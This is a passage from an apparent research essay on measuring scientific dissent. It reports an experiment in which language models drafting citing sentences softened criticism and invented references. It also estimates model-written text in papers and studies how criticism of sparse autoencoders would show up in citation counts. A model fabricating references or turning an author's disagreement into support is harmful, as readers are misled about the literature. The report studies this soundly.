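In one case, the original sentence was that language models lack a working ability to reason about other people's minds. GPT-5.1 filled the gap by writing that this ability can emerge in these models, and cited a different paper. When the original sentence was contrasting, the models' version was also contrasting only 35 to 51 per cent of the time, and was supporting in 12.5 to 31 per cent of cases. The opposite change, from supporting to contrasting, happened in fewer than 8 per cent of cases.

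The labelling does not seem to have caused the difference. A second model, used as a judge, labelled even fewer citations in the replacements as contrasting, between 5 and 10 per cent. Three people compared 77 of GPT-5.1's sentences with the originals. By majority vote, the contrasting share fell from 26 to 18 per cent and the supporting share rose from 37 to 55 per cent.

The models' contrasting citations also went to papers 1.6 to 3.3 years older than the ones authors had picked. Authors tend to contrast their work with recent and less famous papers, where a new disagreement would first appear. Some of the models' references did not exist. Liu and colleagues matched 86.7 per cent of the authors' references to a database, but only 39.5 to 81.9 per cent of the models'. Most of the unmatched references they audited were invented or had the wrong title.

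Drafting papers with language models could lower the measured dissent rate. An author who doubts an earlier result might ask a model to draft the related-work section and leave in a sentence that cites the result as background. The database would then record a neutral citation, even though the author doubts the result.

The experiment does not show how often this happens. The models had to guess what an author wanted to say, whereas a real author can tell the model or give it a draft to edit. Liu and colleagues also had no people fill the same gaps, so we don't know how much criticism a human colleague would have missed. Two results partly answer the objection about guessing. GPT-5.1's share of contrasting citations hardly changed when it had the whole paragraph and the paper's abstract, or when it could search the web. It also wrote more supporting sentences, whereas a cautious guesser would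 have chosen neutral ones. The experiment did not test what a model does to criticism that is already in a draft.

The label "contrasting" covers mere improvements on earlier work as well as real disputes, so the loss of real disputes could be larger or smaller than the loss of contrasting citations. Several of the six models were already old when the study appeared. The "human" sentences date from 2025, and some were probably written with a model's help, so the true human rate may be a little above 19 per cent.

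The possible effect on the overall rate is fairly small. If GPT-5.1 had written half of all citing sentences without guidance, the contrasting share would have fallen from 19 to 16.5 per cent. With the least critical of the six models, it would have fallen to about 15 per cent. A drop of this size could still mislead someone looking for a gradual decline in dissent.

### How much text do models write?

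Estimates of how many papers carry traces of a language model are now high, but they vary by field and by what they count:

| Literature in 2025 | What the estimate counts | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Biomedical papers | Papers with traces anywhere in the main text | 77% |
| Astronomy papers | Papers with traces in the main text | 54% |
| Computer science, excluding reviews | Model-generated content | 18.9% |
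| Computer science, excluding reviews | Papers that a detector flags | 23.3% |
| Computer science reviews | Model-generated content | 28.2% |
| Computer science reviews | Papers that a detector flags | 43.3% |

The biomedical figure comes from Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak (2026), in *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing*, who examined nearly 1.2 million papers. They looked for words that models favour and estimated how common each would have been without models by extending its trend from before 2023. If a share q of papers contain a word, and a share p would have contained it anyway, then

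share of papers written with a model's help ≥ (q − p) / (1 − p)

In December 2025, half of all abstracts contained the word "these", against an expected 33 per cent. At least 25 per cent of the abstracts must then have had a model's help, because the extra 17 points came from the 67 per cent expected to lack the word (0.17/0.67). Earlier studies often used the 17-point gap itself as their estimate, which is one reason their figures were lower. Holzwarth and colleagues combined many such words and estimated that 89 per cent of that month's full papers had a model's help.

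*More than half of recent astronomy papers are written with language-model assistance* (Saad and Ting, 2026) used a similar list of words but allowed for authors learning to avoid them. Its estimate of the share of papers written with model assistance rose to 87 per cent for the first half of 2026. The 2025 estimate depends heavily on assumptions about how authors write without models, and ranges from 36 to about 80 per cent. Only 0.81 per cent of the 2025 papers disclosed using a model, so researchers can't rely on authors' statements to sort papers. The traces are also fading, as the excess of telltale words more than halved between 2023 and 2026.

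The computer science figures, from *LLM-Generated or Human-Written?* (2026), are the closest to AI safety, though they are not specifically about it. They are probably lower than those in the other two studies mainly because that paper tries to count text that models generated, while the other two also count papers that a model only edited. Almost all the astronomers who disclosed using a model said they used it for grammar, clarity or other language editing, which may not change the criticisms they make.

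For measuring dissent, where models are used within a paper matters more than how much they are used overall. Holzwarth and colleagues compared passages of equal length from December 2025 and found traces of model use in 68 per cent of discussion passages and 32 per cent of methods passages. Catalini and colleagues found that most negative citations appear in results and discussion sections. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, the discussion was also the section where models, relative to their own averages, fell furthest short of the authors' share of contrasting citations. So models seem to help most in the part of a paper where losing criticism would most distort a count of dissent.

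To find out whether model editing removes criticism, researchers could ask authors for the drafts they wrote before a model edited them and count how many critical sentences remained afterwards. This would be better than comparing the dissent rates of papers with and without traces of editing. Those traces appeared in 72 per cent of biomedical papers from countries where most people are not native English speakers and in 37 per cent of those from English-speaking countries, and authors in the two groups may differ in how openly they criticise others.

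## What would a count show for one AI safety method, the sparse autoencoder?

Sparse autoencoders are a tool for interpretability research, which tries to work out what happens inside AI models. They make a useful test case because they became popular and then drew heavy criticism within about two years. In 2025, some of the people who had helped develop sparse autoencoders reported that the tool did worse than much simpler methods.

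### What a sparse autoencoder does

When a language model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, called activations, for every word or part of a word. A model seems to represent far more concepts than a layer has numbers, so each number responds to several unrelated things and is hard to interpret on its own.

A sparse autoencoder is a small second network that rewrites the activations as a much longer list of features, nearly all of them zero at any moment, and then approximately rebuilds the original activations from that list. The sparse autoencoders Google DeepMind released for its Gemma 2 models have from about 16,000 to a million features, with perhaps ten or a hundred active at once. Ideally, each feature stands for one thing that people can recognise, such as baseball. Researchers can then read the active features to see what the model is representing.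 They can also steer the model by forcing a feature to stay on. Doing this with the baseball feature, for example, should make the model bring up baseball.

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, give the quantity that training minimises, which in words is

loss = reconstruction error + λ × number of active features

Here λ is the penalty for each active feature. If λ is 0.1, the formula gives 3 for a description with 10 active features and an error of 2, and 5 for one with 40 features and an error of 1, so training favours the first. Researchers hope that each feature will match a concept that the model uses, but the formula has no term that rewards this.

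For coders, that hope can be written as the hypothesis that the features match concepts the network uses, closely enough for researchers to understand or control the network through them. Showing that people can name most features would be easier but not enough, because a feature can have a clear meaning and still play no part in the network's computation.

### The rise

Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues published *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* in September 2023, and a team at Anthropic led by Trenton Bricken published similar work in October. Researchers released seven further designs between April and December 2024. They also applied the method to other kinds of network, including one that plays chess. In a progress update, Google DeepMind's interpretability team said its two main goals were to scale sparse autoencoders to larger models and to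 study their basic science.

Researchers mostly judged the new designs by how accurately they rebuilt the activations. Few tested whether the features helped with a task that other methods could also do. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) listed three successes in such tests, each a detailed study of one example, and knew of only two failures. In the first, from September 2024, Chaudhary and Geiger found the features worse than a model's own neurons at separating facts about geography. In the second, a month later, Farrell, Lau and Conmy found them less effective than other methods at making a model forget knowledge about bioweapons.

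### The criticism of 2025

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared methods for steering a model towards a concept and for detecting the concept in text, using lists of 500 concepts. For steering, a language model rated each answer from 0 to 2 on each of three criteria: fluency, how well it followed the instruction and whether it included the concept. The team then combined the ratings. The detection score is the probability that a method ranks a text containing the concept above one that does not.

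| Method | Steering (0 to 2) | Detection (0.5 is guessing) |
|---|---|---|
| Asking the model in a prompt | 0.894 | 0.929 |
| LoRA, a cheap form of extra training | 0.615 | not tested |
| Difference between average activations with and without the concept | 0.239 | 0.942 |
| Sparse autoencoder, features chosen by their automatic labels | 0.165 | 0.695 |
| Sparse autoencoder, features chosen using labelled examples | 0.157 | 0.917 |

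Choosing features with labelled examples removed most of the gap in detection, so poor labels caused much of it, as Wu and colleagues acknowledge. But a classifier that only counted words did almost as well (0.914), and the better choice of features did not improve steering. Wu and colleagues had a stake in the comparison because they were also introducing their own steering method, though they did not invent the prompts and averages that beat sparse autoencoders.

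Kantamneni and colleagues tested probes, which are simple classifiers that read a property from a model's activations, on 113 datasets. They also made the task harder in ways such as limiting the training data or corrupting the labels. In the standard comparison, probes built on sparse autoencoder features beat ordinary probes on 2.2 per cent of the datasets. When they could use every word of the text instead of only the last, they won on 19.6 per cent of a smaller set of datasets. This fell to 8.7 per cent when the ordinary probes could use every word too.

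In one of their examples, a feature for "living room" scored 0.99 on English sentences but 0.64 after the team translated them into French. The feature had apparently picked up an English phrase rather than the concept of a living room.

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on language models with random weights, which had learned nothing. A language model then wrote an explanation of each feature and tried to use it to recognise where the feature was active. The scores were often similar to those for trained models. Bricken's team had run a similar check in 2023 on a single-layer model, and the scores did distinguish the trained model from the random one. Heap and colleagues found that this gap narrowed in larger models. Features from trained models were still more abstract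 in the later layers, so they do not conclude that the method fails. But their result makes high scores alone weak evidence for the hypothesis.

The most influential criticism may have been a forum post by DeepMind's own team. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues tried using probes to detect harmful requests, including ones disguised by tricks absent from the training data. An ordinary probe scored 0.999 on these, and probes built on sparse autoencoder features did worse. Further training on chat data closed only about half the gap. The team announced that it would deprioritize basic research on the method, and speculated that the field was "over-invested" in it. It kept sparse autoencoders as a tool, partly because they had exposed a flaw in its data, which was that only the harmless prompts contained questions.

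These negative results are less independent than they look. Smith and colleagues' post cites three parallel projects in support, and two of them, by Kantamneni's and Farrell's teams, share authors with the post. Danchev and colleagues' work on drugs and genes gives a reason to discount such agreement. But *AxBench* and the random-network test share no authors with the post or with each other, so the criticism does not all come from one group.

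### The replies

In a comment on the DeepMind post, the interpretability researcher Sam Marks argued that probing does not test the central claims about sparse autoencoders. Even if the features captured a model's concepts perfectly, he wrote, probes built on them might not work much better on unfamiliar data. This is a good objection to treating a failed probe as proof that the features are wrong, but it is less helpful to anyone who wants to use the features to detect harmful requests. Marks also accepted that people who had hoped for a complete and highly accurate account of a model's computation should probably change their minds.

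*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) later tested the matching more directly, using artificial data in which the true features were known. Three of four leading designs recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of these features but still accounted for about 71 per cent of the variation in the data. Real models may differ from the artificial data, but the result shows that a sparse autoencoder can rebuild its input fairly well and still miss most of the features behind it.

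Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns*, concede that the method may be weaker when researchers already know which concept they want. They argue that it is powerful for finding concepts nobody thought to look for, and that the negative results do not test this. Smith and colleagues' discovery about the questions in their data supports this argument slightly, although Kantamneni and colleagues found similar faults in data using ordinary probes.

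Other defenders went back to steering. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) report in *SAEs Are Good for Steering* that most of the gap in *AxBench* closes if researchers choose features by their effect on the model's output instead of by the text that activates them. Jørgensen and Hansen matched features to the tags that users give their posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. On several sites, the chosen features steered about as well as LoRA, but not as well as a prompt. They tested only the best-matched features, so the result shows that some features work well but is weak evidence about a typical one.

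Jørgensen and Hansen wrote in May 2026 that optimism about sparse autoencoders had faded. Research continues on narrower questions. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) finds that the usual statistical scores are a poor way to pick features for steering. In *Look Before You Steer*, Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026) try, with partial success, to predict which features will steer a model easily before anyone runs the model.

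### Where the criticism appeared

The table shows whether three kinds of search would have found each critical document from 2025 and 2026. The second looks for "sparse autoencoder" in the titles on arXiv, the main preprint server for computer science. The third counts critical citations of the two founding papers from 2023.

| Criticism | First appeared | Journal index | arXiv title search | Critical citations of the founding papers |
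|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | arXiv, January 2025 | No | Yes | Probably not |
| Heap and colleagues | arXiv, January 2025 | No | Only under its first title | Probably not |
| Kantamneni and colleagues | arXiv, February 2025 | No | Yes | Probably not |
| Smith and colleagues | Forum, 2025 | No | No | No |
| *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* | arXiv, February 2026 | No | Yes | Not known |

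An index that covers conferences would have found more criticism of sparse autoencoders than one limited to journals, but with a delay. Kantamneni and colleagues' paper later appeared in the proceedings of the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), and *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* was on the ICML programme in 2026.

The citation count detects dissent poorly because the critics were polite about the founding papers. Kantamneni and colleagues say that those papers "demonstrated the promise" of the method, which a classifier would label as neutral or supportive. They disagree most sharply with a later, less prominent piece by Bricken's team, whose result they failed to reproduce. Heap and colleagues use the word "similarly" to introduce their comparison with Bricken's random-network check, because their smaller models behaved the same way. Daly and colleagues found the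 same pattern in Alzheimer's research, where far more articles rejected the amyloid hypothesis than criticised its founding paper.

The arXiv search would have found most of the papers, but their titles can mislead. The random-network study was originally called "Sparse autoencoders can interpret randomly initialized transformers", which a hurried coder could take as praise. Its later title leaves out the method's name. *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability* (2025) looks like dissent from its title, but Smith and colleagues class transcoders as a technique based on sparse autoencoders.

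A search of papers would not have found the DeepMind post, because the team did not think the material suited a paper. The team's earlier update had also shared negative results that were not enough for a paper. A count would have included much of the evidence, which appears in papers the post cites, but it would have missed a leading team's decision to work on something else.

### A codebook for the hypothesis

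A short codebook for this hypothesis could have five categories:

- **Assumes:** the document relies on the hypothesis without arguing for it.
- **Endorses:** it says that the hypothesis is true, or presents evidence and concludes in its favour.
- **Tests:** it presents evidence that could count against the hypothesis but reaches no verdict.
- **Disputes:** it concludes that the hypothesis is false, doubtful or overstated, at least for current sparse autoencoders.
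- **No position:** it does none of these.

If a document tests the hypothesis and reaches a verdict, the verdict decides the code. Applied to fifteen documents, these rules give:

| Document | Date | Code | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cunningham and colleagues | Sept 2023 | Endorses | The title claims highly interpretable features |
| Makelov, Lange and Nanda, on evaluating the method | May 2024 | Tests | The title announces an evaluation |
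| *Contrastive Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Planning of Chess-Playing Agents* | June 2024 | Assumes | Treats earlier work as proof and builds on it |
| *Discover-then-Name*, on image models | July 2024 | Assumes | Uses the features as the concepts a model has learned |
| Wu and colleagues | Jan 2025 | Disputes | Finds the method uncompetitive |
| Heap and colleagues | Jan 2025 | Tests | Questions the scores and leaves the hypothesis open |
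| Kantamneni and colleagues | Feb 2025 | Disputes | Finds fundamental limitations in current versions |
| Smith and colleagues | 2025 | Disputes | Doubts that the features are the right concepts |
| Arad and colleagues | May 2025 | Endorses | Says well-chosen features steer well |
| *Beyond Black Boxes*, on recordings of brain activity | June 2025 | Assumes | Adds the method to make a model interpretable |
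| Peng and colleagues | June 2025 | Endorses | Defends the method for discovering concepts |
| *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* | Feb 2026 | Disputes | Most designs miss most true features |
| Jørgensen and Hansen | May 2026 | Endorses | Finds that chosen features steer as their labels predict |
| *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* | Aug 2026 | Assumes | Looks for better features to steer with |
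| Khan and colleagues | Sept 2026 | Assumes | Looks for features that are easy to steer with |

Four of the fifteen documents dispute the hypothesis, but this doesn't measure how common dissent is in the field, because the documents came from a search for the controversy, which favours critics and the people who answered them. There was also no second coder, and the first two codes are based only on titles.

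A second coder could reasonably code several of the others differently. Kantamneni and colleagues say that their paper is not a "wholesale critique", which might move it to "tests". Peng and colleagues endorse the method for one use but not for another. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) cites their paper under a longer title that ends "not to act on known concepts", and anyone coding from that title might have chosen "disputes". The last two papers could count as taking no position, because a researcher can measure how well a feature steers a model without believing that the feature matches a concept.

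The wording of the hypothesis affects the count even more. If the hypothesis were only that features match concepts, and not that the features are useful, Marks's objection would apply, and *AxBench* would probably move from "disputes" to "tests" or "no position".

### What a count in 2024 would have shown

None of the four documents from 2023 and 2024 in the table disputes the hypothesis. The introduction to Kantamneni and colleagues' paper covers slightly more of the literature as it stood at the end of 2024. Besides the two founding papers, it cites 14 that improve, use, study or benchmark sparse autoencoders, three that report success on a practical task and two that report failure. The two reports of failure make up about 11 per cent of those 19 papers. The true dissent rate was probably lower, because Kantamneni and colleagues were looking for failures and knew of only these two.

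A count of papers in 2024 would therefore probably have produced a warning, since most papers built on the method and very few disputed it. Whether the warning would have been correct depends on what it was taken to mean.

A count would have been a correct warning that enthusiasm had run ahead of the evidence. Researchers could have run the random-network test on larger models in 2024, and they could also have done a broad comparison with simple probes. They produced seven new designs before anyone published such a comparison. When Kantamneni and colleagues later tested eight designs, the newer ones showed no statistically significant improvement at probing.

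A count would most likely have given a false alarm of premature consensus. Researchers had put a great deal of effort into the method, but they had not treated as settled the hypothesis that its features match a model's concepts. They were already publishing evaluations and descriptions of the features' faults. A survey in 2024 could have checked this by asking them how likely they thought the hypothesis was to be true. The first negative results came about a year after the founding papers, and the broad tests followed within another five months. That was soon after the method was introduced, but researchers had already done a lot of work on it by then.

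Most of the dissent also came from people who worked on sparse autoencoders. Senthooran Rajamanoharan, who had led the work on two of the 2024 designs, co-wrote both the probing paper and the DeepMind post. Three of the four researchers who ran the random-network study had developed their own sparse autoencoder variants. In *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing*, a forum post about their probing paper, Kantamneni and Joshua Engels wrote that they "really wanted SAEs to win". Wu and colleagues were closer to outsiders, since they were promoting a rival method, but they too work on interpretability.
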